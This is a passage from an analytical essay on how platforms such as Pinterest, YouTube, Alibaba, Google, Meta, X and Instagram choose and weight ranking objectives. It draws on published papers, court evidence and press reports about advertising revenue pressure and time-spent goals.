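To learn which weights work, Pinterest gave a random pair to 1.25 per cent of requests. Only chance decided who got which weights, so keen users could not distort the results as they do in records of ordinary use. The method is also far cheaper than a retention test for every pair, because it measures responses that arrive at once. After 14 days of such data, a neural network could estimate the chance of each reward for any request under any of the 49 pairs. The system then picks the pair with the highest value of:

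α × (chance of seeing related Pins) + (1 − α) × (chance of a save)

People choose α, a number between 0 and 1. This invented example compares two of the 49 pairs for two users.

| User and pair of weights | Chance of a save | Chance of related Pins | Value at α = 0.2 | Value at α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent saver, high save weight | 0.12 | 0.40 | **0.176** | 0.204 |
| Frequent saver, high related-Pin weight | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.174 | **0.211** |
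| Rare saver, high save weight | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.096 | 0.134 |
| Rare saver, high related-Pin weight | 0.015 | 0.47 | **0.106** | **0.152** |

At α = 0.2 the two users get different weights, although the company's stated trade-off is the same for both. Raising α to 0.3 changes the frequent saver's weights but not the rare saver's.

Pinterest tried 25 values of α on another seven days of random requests. For each value, it kept only the requests where the random pair matched the system's choice, and averaged what those users did. It then discarded every value that another value beat on both goals. The remaining values form a Pareto frontier, where doing better on one goal always means doing worse on the other. Managers choose one of these values and can change it later without retraining.

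### The live tests

Pinterest tested three values of α for two weeks, each on 1 per cent of home-feed traffic. The table shows how results changed compared with the old fixed weights. A successful session is one with at least one important positive action.

| α | Saves: forecast | Saves: live | Related Pins: forecast | Related Pins: live | Successful sessions: live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% | −0.09% |
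| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% | −0.02% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% | +0.13% |

The control works in that a higher α led to more related-Pin views and fewer saves. Zhou and colleagues report correlations of 0.999 and 0.986 between forecast and result, but with only three points, a high correlation mostly means that the forecasts were in the right order. At α = 0.24, the forecast gain in related Pins was about four times the actual gain.

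In a second test, Pinterest set α separately for three groups of users, using only settings for which it had forecast no loss on either goal. Among the least active users, it had forecast that two of the settings would increase saves by 3.12 and 0.70 per cent, but saves fell by 1.42 and 2.44 per cent. The correlation for that group was still 0.93, so managers who relied on it would have trusted forecasts of gains for settings that reduced saves.

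Varying the weights by request seems to help. Pinterest tested fixed weights set to the learned system's averages, such as 11.83 for related Pins. With these, successful sessions rose by 0.02 per cent and saves fell by 0.24 per cent. With the learned weights, successful sessions rose by 0.11 per cent and saves rose by 0.12 per cent. A person could have found better fixed weights by trial and error, but no fixed weights can treat the two users in the example differently.

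### Finding a goal worth learning from

Saves and related-Pin views are still proxies, and the system ignores anything that happens after the current request. In a separate project at Pinterest, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts retention. They took users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks and asked what distinguished the roughly 4 per cent who then became active on at least three days a week for two weeks.

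Saves, exploring related Pins and deep engagement with varied subjects predicted this change even after the analysis controlled for how many Pins each person had seen. Clicks and light browsing across many subjects, like many other kinds of activity, had seemed to predict it before that adjustment, but afterwards both became negative predictors. These results fit the workshop's rule of thumb, though they are correlations and the model predicted only moderately well.

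Pinterest turned the findings into "downstream rewards", which credit a Pin with what the user does afterwards:

reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the value of the user's next action, r₂ is the value of the one after, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the credit for later actions. If γ were 0.8, a save at the third step would count 0.64 times as much as a save at the first. The ranking model predicts such rewards, and a search program looks for weights for them that would improve retention without lowering immediate engagement. The gain of 0.1 per cent in weekly users came from a reward of this kind.

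In another reward, Pinterest penalised Pins that people opened and left within a second, and the overall figures for the home feed improved. By measuring for longer and looking at groups of users separately, the company found that retention and engagement were getting worse among less frequent users, who often went on to do something useful after a shorter look. The penalty was also drawing activity away from other parts of Pinterest. The company cut the limit to half a second for these users, after which the number of successful sessions rose by 0.16 per cent and the trends in daily and weekly use were positive for both frequent and less frequent users.

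### YouTube's learned ranking function

YouTube had made a similar change two years earlier. Its previous system combined predictions using a formula that engineers had written and a search program had tuned. YouTube replaced the formula with a small neural network trained to maximise viewers' satisfaction over time (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Learned Ranking Function*).

The network estimates a video's "lift": the satisfaction to expect if the user clicks on it, minus the satisfaction to expect if they leave the list without clicking. The second figure is not zero, since somebody who ignores the suggestions beside a video may return to the home page and find something there. YouTube then ranks by:

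lift × chance of a click / (chance of a click + chance of leaving)

Suppose video A has a lift of 4, and a user who looks at it is as likely to leave as to click. It scores 2. Video B has a lift of only 3, but the user is five times as likely to click as to leave, so it scores 2.5 and ranks first. B is less likely to end the user's search before they reach the other videos.

The first version, which did not account for users leaving the list, raised YouTube's main satisfaction metric by 0.21 per cent, and adding the chance of leaving raised it by another 0.66 per cent. When the team treated leaving the list as worth nothing, satisfaction from the list's own suggestions rose by 0.2 per cent, but the metric for YouTube as a whole fell by 0.46 per cent. A learned system set to maximise satisfaction from the list alone would therefore have lowered satisfaction across YouTube.

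YouTube also has secondary goals. When the weights were fixed, a change to the model's architecture shifted one of these goals by 13.15 per cent, although nobody had intended to change the balance. Engineers now specify how closely the final score must correlate with each secondary goal, and software recalculates the weights to meet that requirement. With this method, the same architecture change shifted the goal by 1.46 per cent, which kept the balance closer to what the engineers had chosen.

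### DCEO: new goal, new weights

The clearest evidence that weights can follow a stated goal comes from shopping search at Alibaba. *DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts with 17 existing predictions, such as the chance of a click or of a purchase above a certain value. One model gives them weights that add up to 1. A second model estimates how much the user's total clicks, purchases or spending over four days would rise if the weighted score rose by 5 per cent. The first model learns to choose the weights that maximise this estimated rise.

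Zhang and colleagues trained the system on four goals, one at a time. These are the average weights for six of the predictions; the other eleven make up the remainder.

| Stated goal over four days | Click | Any purchase | Purchase above 10 | Above 30 | Above 100 | Above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Purchases | 0.531 | 0.101 | 0.256 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
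| Sales value | 0.404 | 0.032 | 0.154 | 0.079 | 0.105 | 0.205 |
| Purchases + 0.1 × sales value | 0.407 | 0.000 | 0.056 | 0.098 | 0.103 | 0.187 |

Optimising for sales value instead of purchases shifts weight towards expensive goods, as a sensible manager would want. Clicks still have a large weight, presumably because people who look at more products buy more.

The weights come from training on past data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of cause and effect could be biased, because they come from ordinary usage records rather than from random weights like Pinterest's. The live test covered only sales value. Over 41 days, the new score raised sales by 0.36 per cent compared with a conventional prediction of sales value, but this doesn't confirm that each weight is right.

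### Where people still set the numbers

Even these systems learn only part of the ranking formula. Alibaba adds the learned score as one more term to a formula whose other weights stay fixed, and Pinterest lets its system vary only two weights. X still ranks by a weighted sum whose weights it sets by hand. *ReAlign* (Yan and Li, 2025), a design from the finance company Intuit Credit Karma for ordering a final list, learns almost everything else but keeps "manually specified" weights for the different kinds of engagement, on the grounds that these express the company's preferences. The companion paper, *SurvEval*, leaves learning such weights for each user to future work.

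At Google Discover, language-model agents propose the weights and learn from live tests. People still set the main metrics and review each test before it starts.

### A cleaner choice or a hidden one

On a favourable reading, these systems give owners the kind of control they always wanted. No owner has a view on whether a comment should be worth 15 likes or 30. Facebook's staff had to guess at such numbers in 2018, and it was hard to tell afterwards whether a bad result came from the goal or from the weights they had guessed. When software derives the weights from the goal, the owner can change the goal and expect the ranking to follow. Pinterest's managers can also see a range of trade-offs before choosing one, whereas they used to compare only the few tests someone had run.

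The first row of Alibaba's table supports the unfavourable reading. When the goal was clicks, the system put 99.9 per cent of the weight on clicks. A learned system does not protect anything the goal omits. A committee setting weights by hand would probably have left some weight on purchases, out of caution or habit, and that would have limited the damage from a badly chosen goal.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pinterest's advertising team let a model choose the weights for each ad request and tried several rewards. A reward that combined expected revenue with clicks and conversions (purchases, for example) raised the click rate by 9.71 per cent and the conversion rate by 1.26 per cent, with no significant change in revenue. A reward based on expected revenue alone raised revenue by 0.23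 per cent but cut the conversion rate by 6.29 per cent. Advertisers pay for conversions, so a company that kept the second reward could later lose more revenue than it first gained. The model optimised only immediate rewards, so its choice of weights could not reflect that risk.

Trade-offs also become harder for outsiders to inspect. When X published its weights, a reader could check a claimed "15x boost" and find that it was fourfold. Pinterest couldn't publish a single weight for a save, because the weight is different for each request. But hand-set weights can also mislead. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a platform where one item's effective weight was 67 times lower than the number its operators had entered, because an unrelated traffic-limiting system had altered it.

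Learned systems narrow the gap between the goal and the weights, which gives more control to an owner with a good measure of what they want. They don't narrow the gap between the measure and the purpose, which can matter more as systems improve, as Netflix found with its proxy rewards. People must also still judge how much one thing is worth in terms of another. In the more successful reward for Pinterest's ads, people chose the numbers by hand. In campaigns that sought clicks, a predicted click counted 1.0 and a click lasting over 30 seconds added 0.5. In campaigns that sought conversions, those figures were 0.1 and 0.4, and a conversion counted 0.5.

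## Google Search and others: does advertising revenue dictate the objective?

Somebody has to choose the goal whether people or software set the weights, but critics often doubt that the owner of an ad-funded platform can choose it freely. The strict version of their argument is that such a platform must maximise attention because it sells attention to advertisers. An owner who announced another goal, such as satisfaction or better conversation, would then only appear to have a choice, because the company would soon drop or weaken any metric that cost it money.

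If this is right, we should expect ad-funded companies to give up such metrics, whoever owns the companies, and subscription-funded companies to choose different ones. It would count against the argument if subscription services pursued the same goals, if owners accepted lasting losses for another goal, or if advertisers paid less for some kinds of attention. Companies rarely reveal how revenue affects these decisions. Google had to, because the US Justice Department sued it for illegally maintaining its search monopoly and used its executives' emails as evidence at the 2023 trial.

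### Google's revenue emergency of 2019

Google Search makes its money from ads that appear on the same page as the ordinary, or "organic", results. Advertisers can't pay to rank higher in the organic results, and separate teams run ads and organic search. In early 2019 Ben Gomes led search and Prabhakar Raghavan led advertising.

On 1 February finance staff asked the search team to raise its targets for daily desktop users by 2 million in the US and 1 million in Germany. The increase was tiny compared with the headline target of 1.85 billion, but colleagues elsewhere in the company had quotas that depended on it. Shashi Thakur, who led much of search engineering, refused. In the email thread *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, 2019), he wrote that the ads team could adjust a model to reach a revenue figure, but that he had no way to fine-tune the number of daily users.

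Four days later the ads executive Jerry Dischler declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem, because search revenue was likely to end the quarter well below target. Fisher, from the team behind Google's Chrome browser, forwarded the announcement to Gomes (Fisher, 2019, *CONFIDENTIAL*). Dischler blamed slow growth in the number of searches, late launches by his own team and weak spending in industries such as cars and financial services. He asked the search and Chrome teams for one person each to find out why searches had slowed. He also asked the recipients not to spread the message, since Google prided itself on not making its teams worry about revenue.

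Meanwhile the two sides were arguing over a 2019 goal of increasing commercial queries (searches by people who may want to buy something) by 2 per cent. A colleague had the number removed from the company's published goals because she feared a leak would raise investors' expectations. Dischler was unhappy, and the search team went on discussing what it could promise him.

Nick Fox, the head of product for search, explained the conflict by comparing Google to a factory:

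revenue = price × quantity

The ads team worked methodically on how much each search earned, and felt that the search team was not doing enough about the number of searches. Fox agreed, because the search team was not trying to maximise revenue or even queries, but he still preferred his own team's approach. The ads team's methods had brought strong revenue growth, but also two and a half screens of ads on some mobile searches.

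On 6 February Gomes wrote that his team was "getting too close to the money". He was willing to help investigate a loss of queries, but not a loss of revenue.

The emergency lasted seven weeks, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023). Google met its targets because the ads team had raised revenue per search, while the number of queries remained weak. Raghavan told Gomes that the full-year plan would need "drastic steps on the query side".

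### Why more queries can mean worse search

Gomes drafted a reply that he never sent. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) records the lawyers reading parts of it aloud in court. He wrote that Google could easily get more queries in the short term by making search worse, for instance by turning off spelling correction. The table uses an invented example to show why worse search can produce more queries. Each "need" in it is one thing that somebody wants to find out.

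| | Needs | Queries per need | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction on | 100 | 1.5 | 150 |
| Correction off, at first | 100 | 1.8 | 180 |
| Correction off, after some users leave | 90 | 1.8 | 162 |

A short test would show a 20 per cent rise in queries. Even after people took a tenth of their needs elsewhere, queries would still be 8 per cent above the original level.

Nobody proposed turning off spelling correction, and Gomes testified that he would never have considered it. But he also claimed that judging launches by the number of queries would have a "subtly bad effect" even if Google ruled out the obviously bad changes. He did not explain how, but one likely reason is that a team that tests hundreds of small changes and keeps those that raise queries will unintentionally keep some that merely slow people down.

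Thakur had made a related point by comparing search to a shopping mall, where each shop was a task, each product examined was a query and each purchase was a click on an ad. His team wanted people to come back to the mall often and to finish quickly in each shop. Quick visits might mean that people examined fewer products at first, but more over the years.

Gomes and Raghavan eventually agreed to replace the number of queries with a metric called semantic user needs. It counts similar queries from one visit once, so a search for "costume" followed by one for "Halloween costume" counts as a single need. In the example above, the new metric would stay at 100 when Google turned off spelling correction and fall to 90 as people left, so the change would never look like a success.

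The metric still has a gap, because a person who gives up after one bad page of results also counts as one need. Gomes said it measured how useful Google was for a variety of needs, which was "not quite" the user's experience. The metric also conflicted with advertising less than one might expect. A government lawyer cited a Google presentation in which needs that took only one or two queries accounted for 78 per cent of revenue. Gomes did not remember the presentation, and the figure means little without knowing what share of all needs take one or two queries. But it suggests that Google did not depend on keeping people searching for the same thing.

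### Asking Chrome for more searches

The pressure continued after the metric changed. Many searches start in Chrome's address bar, so the ads team turned to Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome. In *Important SQV Update*, Dischler (2019) set out what he wanted from Sabharwal in April and May: first to reverse a sudden loss of revenue from desktop searches, and in the longer run to use Chrome to increase searches while improving the product.

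Sabharwal's team quickly prepared two changes to the address bar's suggestions that increased queries, and began testing a higher position for search suggestions. In return, he wanted to keep an earlier change to the address bar. Undoing it would have produced more searches, but Sabharwal wrote that everyone agreed it would be worse for users. Some people in the test group had noticed the old version and reported it as a bug. Fox accepted that the new version was better for users, but he doubted it mattered much to them, and the revenue at stake looked large.

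On 3 May Dischler asked again whether to undo the change. If Google missed its plan, he wrote, the sales team would miss its quota for a second quarter and the share price would suffer. He did not want staff to hear that they were doing this "because the Ads team needs revenue". Sabharwal had already objected on commercial grounds, arguing that if small annoyances drove people away from Chrome, Google would lose far more searches and have no way to get them back. The thread ends without a decision.

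These emails are good evidence that a shortfall in advertising revenue can lead a company to consider making its product worse. They also contain evidence against the strict argument. Google had launched the disputed change seven months earlier with the ads team's approval, and the change affected queries exactly as the company had expected. So Google had knowingly accepted fewer searches for a better browser when revenue was healthy, and it reconsidered when it was about to miss a forecast.

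### Google's reply

In court Gomes played down the emails. He had written one at six in the morning, in frustration over how to set a shared goal, and he said the ads team also wanted to keep users for the long run. A Google spokesman told reporters that neither the ads nor the ads systems affect the organic results.

The dispute resumed in April 2024, when the writer Ed Zitron published an essay, "The Man Who Killed Google Search". He accused Raghavan, who had replaced Gomes as head of search in 2020, of pushing Gomes out and making search worse for profit. Google repeated its denial to Search Engine Roundtable and pointed to Dischler's testimony that the organic team takes no data from the ads team to decide rankings. Zitron published a reply, "In Response To Google", arguing that advertising software may not affect the results, but that advertising executives had pressed the people responsible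 for them.

Google's denial does not address this point, because executives can change a ranking system that uses no advertising data by giving its engineers a different metric. But the emails do not support all of Zitron's case. He suspects that Google undid earlier quality improvements in a March 2019 update, and cites an analysis in which 75 per cent of the sites that gained from it had lost ground in updates the year before. That pattern would also appear if Google were correcting its own mistakes, and Google says the update was meant to improve quality. Raghavan's promotion also does not show why Gomes left.

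### What a simple model predicts

Economists often treat ads as a price that users pay in annoyance instead of money. This alone is enough to refute the strict argument. Suppose a user spends 60 minutes a day on a platform without ads, and two minutes less for each ad the platform shows per hour. With *a* ads per hour:

ads seen per day = a × (60 − 2a) / 60

| Ads per hour | Minutes per day | Ads seen per day |
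|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 4.2 |

A platform that maximised attention would show no ads. If every ad earns the same, the platform makes the most money at 15 ads per hour, where it gets half the attention it would get without ads.

The critics' argument applies better to the ranking than to the number of ads. Once a company has fixed how many ads it shows per hour, a ranking that increases the time users spend also increases revenue. The four feeds from the earlier example of an impulsive and a reflective self show how ad funding compares with a subscription. Suppose the ad-funded platform earns 1 for each item watched, and the subscription platform charges a fee per visit, in the same units as the value the user gets. The reflective self pays only if the visit is worth more than the fee.

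| Feed | Items watched | Value to the user | Ad revenue | Revenue with a fee of 1 | Revenue with a fee of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Better | 6 | 3.0 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| More tempting | 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Much more tempting | 7.3 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 0 | 0 |

The ad-funded platform earns the same from the better feed as from the more tempting one, and earns most from the feed worth least to the user. A fee of 2 makes both tempting feeds unprofitable, but a fee of 1 rules out only the worse one, so a cheap subscription gives the company little reason to prefer the better feed. The annoyance of ads also limits the platform, because if the ads with each item reduced its value to the user by 0.05, a visit to the worst feed would have negative value and the user would stop coming.

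So the model predicts that ad-funded platforms will tolerate more temptation than subscription services do, but not that they must maximise attention. It also predicts that both will care about retention. Netflix pursued retention when nearly all its revenue came from fees, and TikTok chose it as a goal while selling ads. A platform's pursuit of retention is therefore poor evidence that advertisers dictated its objective.

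Changing the business model would not remove the underlying problem, because a platform that ignores profit can still misread its users. Kleinberg and colleagues add that anyone who mainly blames profit still needs a model of users' conflicting wishes, because the damage depends on how profit-seeking interacts with users' psychology.

Finally, all these calculations assume that every minute or item earns the same, which is not true at Google. A search engine can earn a lot from people who stay for less than a minute. Someone looking for a new washing machine is worth more to advertisers than someone checking the capital of France, which is why the ads team cared about commercial queries in particular.

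### Meta's limit on lost revenue

*Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, a Reuters investigation from November 2025 reprinted in Gulf Times, uses internal Meta documents to examine fraudulent advertising on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Late in 2024 Meta estimated that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to give it.

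According to one document, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue. Meta took in $90 billion in those six months, so the limit was about $135 million. It applied to revenue lost from blocking both scams and honest ads mistaken for them. Stone said that the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager in charge told colleagues, "We have specific revenue guardrails," and so seems to have understood it as one.

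Meta estimated that the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. The team's limit on lost revenue was less than 4 per cent of that. The team could do more than this comparison suggests, because ads compete in an auction. If Meta removes an ad from a scammer who would have paid $10 for a place, and the next bidder pays $9, Meta loses only $1. But a team with a limit on lost revenue will still avoid removing ads from scammers who pay far more than anyone else.

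Meta also banned advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95 per cent chance of fraud. Below that threshold, it charged suspected scammers more. If an honest advertiser bids $5 and Meta applies a 50 per cent penalty to a suspect, the suspect must bid more than $7.50 to win. Meta would sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each one. Stone said tests showed fewer reports of scams and a slight fall in advertising revenue, so Meta did accept some loss.

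Meta's targets are consistent with this. After executives presented a plan to Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, they aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams and other banned ads from 10.1 per cent to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025 and to 5.8 per cent in 2027. They had described this as a moderate approach that would concentrate on countries where Meta expected regulators to act soon. Stone said in Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* in December 2025 that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year.

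This evidence concerns which ads Meta accepts, and only indirectly how it ranks posts. It is relevant because concern for revenue determined how quickly Meta made a correction that it considered right. Meta showed the same concern in individual cases. When enforcement staff proposed closing fraudulent accounts, it wanted assurance that its growth teams would not object "given the revenue impact" (Fortune, 2025). Zuckerberg had put a similar condition on corrections to the News Feed in 2020, but the metric he protected then was meaningful social interactions.

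Meta could have afforded a much higher limit, however, and decided against it. In 2025 it planned to spend as much as $72 billion on data centres and other investments, mostly to develop AI, and Zuckerberg assured investors that the advertising business could pay for it. The $135 million was about 0.2 per cent of that sum.

### Ads between safe posts on X

Advertisers also care about what appears next to their ads, which can conflict with maximising engagement. Many refuse to advertise beside violent or hateful posts, a concern the industry calls brand safety. YouTube developed "quality watch time" after an advertiser boycott, and the code for X's feed accounts for brand safety.

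Musk promised to publish the code that X uses to select ads as well as posts, PPC Land reported. The release in May included the part that decides where ads go. According to *xAI* (Bessi, 2026), an engineer's reading of the code, it does not seem to include the auction that chooses them. X gives each post a risk rating, and a post that quotes another gets the worse of their two ratings. Advertisers can also name accounts and words that they don't want next to their ads.

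X has two methods of placing ads. One keeps the posts in their ranked order and puts an ad only where the posts directly above and below are both safe. The other pairs up safe posts, puts an ad inside each pair, and spreads the remaining posts between the pairs. Here is an invented feed of ten posts, numbered by rank, with the risky ones in bold:

| Method | Resulting feed |
|---|---|
| No ads | 1, **2**, 3, **4**, 5, **6**, 7, 8, **9**, 10 |
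| Use safe gaps | 1, **2**, 3, **4**, 5, **6**, 7, *ad*, 8, **9**, 10 |
| Reorder the posts | 1, *ad*, 3, **2**, **4**, 5, *ad*, 7, **6**, **9**, 8, *ad*, 10 |

Reordering makes room for three ads instead of one, and no post moves more than one place relative to the others. But if the four risky posts had ranked first to fourth, the top post would have dropped to third, behind two posts that users were less likely to respond to. Bessi suspects that X is still testing the two methods against each other.

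The second method reorders posts for revenue after the value model has ranked them. This partly supports the critics, because the owner's formula alone does not determine the final order. But the code also shows why an ad-funded platform may not want the most engaging feed possible. With the first method, a feed full of angry, risky posts has few places for ads, so promoting such posts to increase engagement could reduce revenue. Reordering weakens the incentive to avoid promoting them, because X can keep the risky posts and still sell the places between safe ones, as long as there are enough safe posts.

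### Owners whom shareholders cannot outvote

At Meta and at Google's parent company, Alphabet, the founders hold shares with ten votes each, while other shares have one vote or none. If every other share has one vote, a founder who owns a fraction *x* of the company has a majority when:

10x > 1 − x

This is true once *x* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A founder with that stake can outvote all the other shareholders but bears only about a tenth of any fall in the company's value. Zuckerberg used this freedom in 2018, when he accepted less time spent on Facebook, although he also expected the remaining time to be more profitable. Voting control lets an owner accept losses but doesn't make him willing to, and in 2025 his company limited how much revenue it would lose to fight fraud.

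Founders' voting control does not remove pressure from below. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held a majority of Alphabet's votes in 2019, so no other shareholder could have forced them to demand more searches. Neither took part in the email threads. The pressure came from forecasts, sales quotas and the share price, and Dischler appealed to colleagues by arguing that another fall in the shares would hurt the morale of staff who lived in expensive cities. Thakur wrote that the founders had separated search from ads for a good reason. But they had left their managers to defend the separation, and Fox expected that requests for revenue would be the "new reality" of their jobs.

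Musk has more freedom in this respect because he took Twitter private, so the company has no stock-market forecast to miss. But X still built software to fit more ads between safe posts.

### How much choice remains

The strict argument that advertising revenue dictates the objective fails, because Google could count queries, daily users or semantic needs and still run a very profitable business. The choice mattered a great deal to users, since only some of these metrics improve when a search engine answers quickly. Gomes won the dispute over the metric while revenue was under pressure, partly because he could say that his choice would also bring growth.

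Advertising revenue still influences the objective, even if it does not dictate it. Whenever an ad-funded company falls behind its plan, someone has to defend the metrics that reduce revenue, but not those that raise it. The best defence is usually that the loss will pay for itself later, as Sabharwal argued about Chrome. That argument fails when a change would help users but reduce revenue permanently. The owner then has to be willing to accept the loss, and the evidence from Google and Meta shows executives accepting small or temporary losses much more readily than large ones.

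Owners can also change which metrics earn them money by changing how they sell ads. In 2026 Google announced that AI would reshape its search page and that ads would appear inside the AI's answers. Olson (2026), in *Google's AI Shift Is Causing a Collective Freak-Out*, reported that advertisers were alarmed, which suggests they weren't dictating the change. If one complete answer can carry the ads that several pages of results used to carry, Google loses less when people stop after a single query, and the conflict of 2019 becomes less severe. But ads inside an answer give the company a financial interest in what the answer recommends.

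## Instagram: time-spent goals in court and in law

As with Google, it took lawsuits to reveal how Meta sets goals for Instagram, the photo and video app it has owned since 2012. In 2026 several US states and a young woman in Los Angeles took Meta to trial, accusing it of designing the app to hook children. Meta replied that years earlier it had stopped setting goals for how much time people spend on the app. The evidence partly supports both sides, because a company can drop a metric as a headline goal and still forecast it, use it in tests and feed it into the ranking.

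### Time-spent targets from 2015 to 2026

Time spent was plainly a goal in the mid-2010s. Zuckerberg wrote in a 2015 email that he wanted the time users spent to rise by 12 per cent in 2016, according to Briefly's *Zuckerberg testifies in landmark social media addiction trial*, a digest of press coverage. An internal 2016 email, quoted in The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*, gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reported that the Los Angeles jury also saw goals for increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13.

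In a deposition reported by Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg said that time spent had been one of the major engagement goals, and that Meta had focused on other metrics since "sometime during 2017". Education Week (2026) reports that he told the Los Angeles jury the company now aimed for usefulness, and that people will use something more if it is valuable to them. He had previously told Congress that he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing the time people spend.

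The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, then showed the jury later documents with "milestones" for Instagram. The Daily Journal reports that the milestones were for daily use to rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. That is a rise of 15 per cent in three years, or a little under 5 per cent a year, which is much slower than the growth Zuckerberg had wanted for 2016. Zuckerberg answered that time spent was a "proxy" for whether people found the app valuable.

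Whether the milestones contradict what he told Congress depends on how managers used them. A company may forecast time spent to plan its advertising sales, and nobody has to change what they do if the forecast is wrong. But if a team had to explain a shortfall, or lost bonuses over it, the milestone was a target, whatever it was called. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* that platforms often tie employees' performance measures to engagement. It did not say whether Instagram ties them to time spent.

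### Sessions instead of minutes

Instagram's top data scientist told a Tennessee jury that the company tries to increase teenagers' "sessions", or separate visits to the app, and not their minutes. He admitted that their time had been rising too, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. The two metrics are linked:

time per day = sessions per day × minutes per session

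Suppose people open Instagram ten times a day for four minutes each time, a total of 40 minutes. If they start opening it 11.5 times a day and the length of each visit stays the same, the total rises to 46 minutes. Instagram could therefore have reached its milestone without giving any team a time-spent goal.

Still, replacing a time goal with a sessions goal changes a team's incentives. A team that has to raise sessions gains nothing from longer visits, and it can benefit from a change that shortens them if people return more often. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, visits are also better evidence of value than minutes, because they reflect a considered decision.

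That assumption is more plausible for the decision to use Instagram at all than for the tenth visit of the day. Max Eulenstein, a vice-president of product, wrote in January 2021 that nobody wakes up wanting to maximise how often they open Instagram, "but that's exactly what our product teams are trying to do". Another employee's email named "sneaking a look at your phone in the middle of Chemistry" as something to optimise for. TechDaily's *Meta Loses Two Landmark Cases, Paving the Way for More Lawsuits* quotes both emails, along with Meta's reply that many of the documents are nearly ten years old and that "we do not goal on teen time spent today". Eulenstein wrote after the goal had changed, and his email suggests that the new goal had the same weakness.

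In August 2026 a Meta executive told the Tennessee jury that maximising time spent would make Instagram's ads less lucrative (MLex (2026)). This commercial reason is believable, since Zuckerberg had said much the same about Facebook in 2018, and it makes Meta's choice of metric weak evidence of concern for users. One insider had described the algorithm as "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way", according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. This is compatible with the executive's testimony, because engagement includes much besides time.

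### What Meta told its investors

On its earnings call in July 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Meta announced that its largest ranking update yet for Reels had raised Instagram sessions by 15 basis points, or 0.15 per cent. Somebody who opens the app ten times a day would open it five or six more times a year, an increase no single user would notice. The figure measures visits, although TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* described a sharp increase in time spent.

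This is a good result for Meta. It turns every billion sessions into 1,001.5 million, a gain five times the one Bakhshi and colleagues got from their survey question about returning to the platform. But a single ranking launch contributes little towards a milestone. Raising sessions by 15 per cent, enough to turn 40 minutes into 46 if visits stay the same length, would take about 93 launches of this size. Steady progress on such a metric comes from many teams working on it for years, which requires the sort of shared goal the lawsuits were about.

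Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth*, reports from the October call that time per Instagram user reached a record in the third quarter, and that ranking launches had raised time on Reels by over 4 per cent. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, partly credited a model that ranks a sequence of videos together instead of scoring each one separately, and partly "richer watch time signals". If Reels made up half of a 46-minute day, 4 per cent would be about 0.9 minutes a day, or five and a half hours a year. The milestones had implied a rise of two minutes a day each year. Some of the extra viewing may have replaced other uses of Instagram.

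Li's statement and the testimony in Tennessee can both be true. A ranking system can use watch time to learn what interests people while its goal is sessions, and time spent can rise as a side effect. But Meta measures how its ranking changes affect time spent, and it presents increases to shareholders as a success. An outsider could tell whether Meta is optimising for sessions or time only by seeing how it treats a launch that raises one and lowers the other.

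### Verdicts and settlements

The Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, liable for harming the plaintiff, known as Kaley or K.G.M., and awarded her $6 million in total (Fortune, 2026). In June, the judge rejected the companies' attempts to undo the verdict. Both appealed in July, according to *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026).

In March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. In the second stage of the case, in August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment (PPC Land). He also ordered warnings and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 in the state. He set no deadline for these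 changes, and Meta planned to appeal (PBS, 2026).

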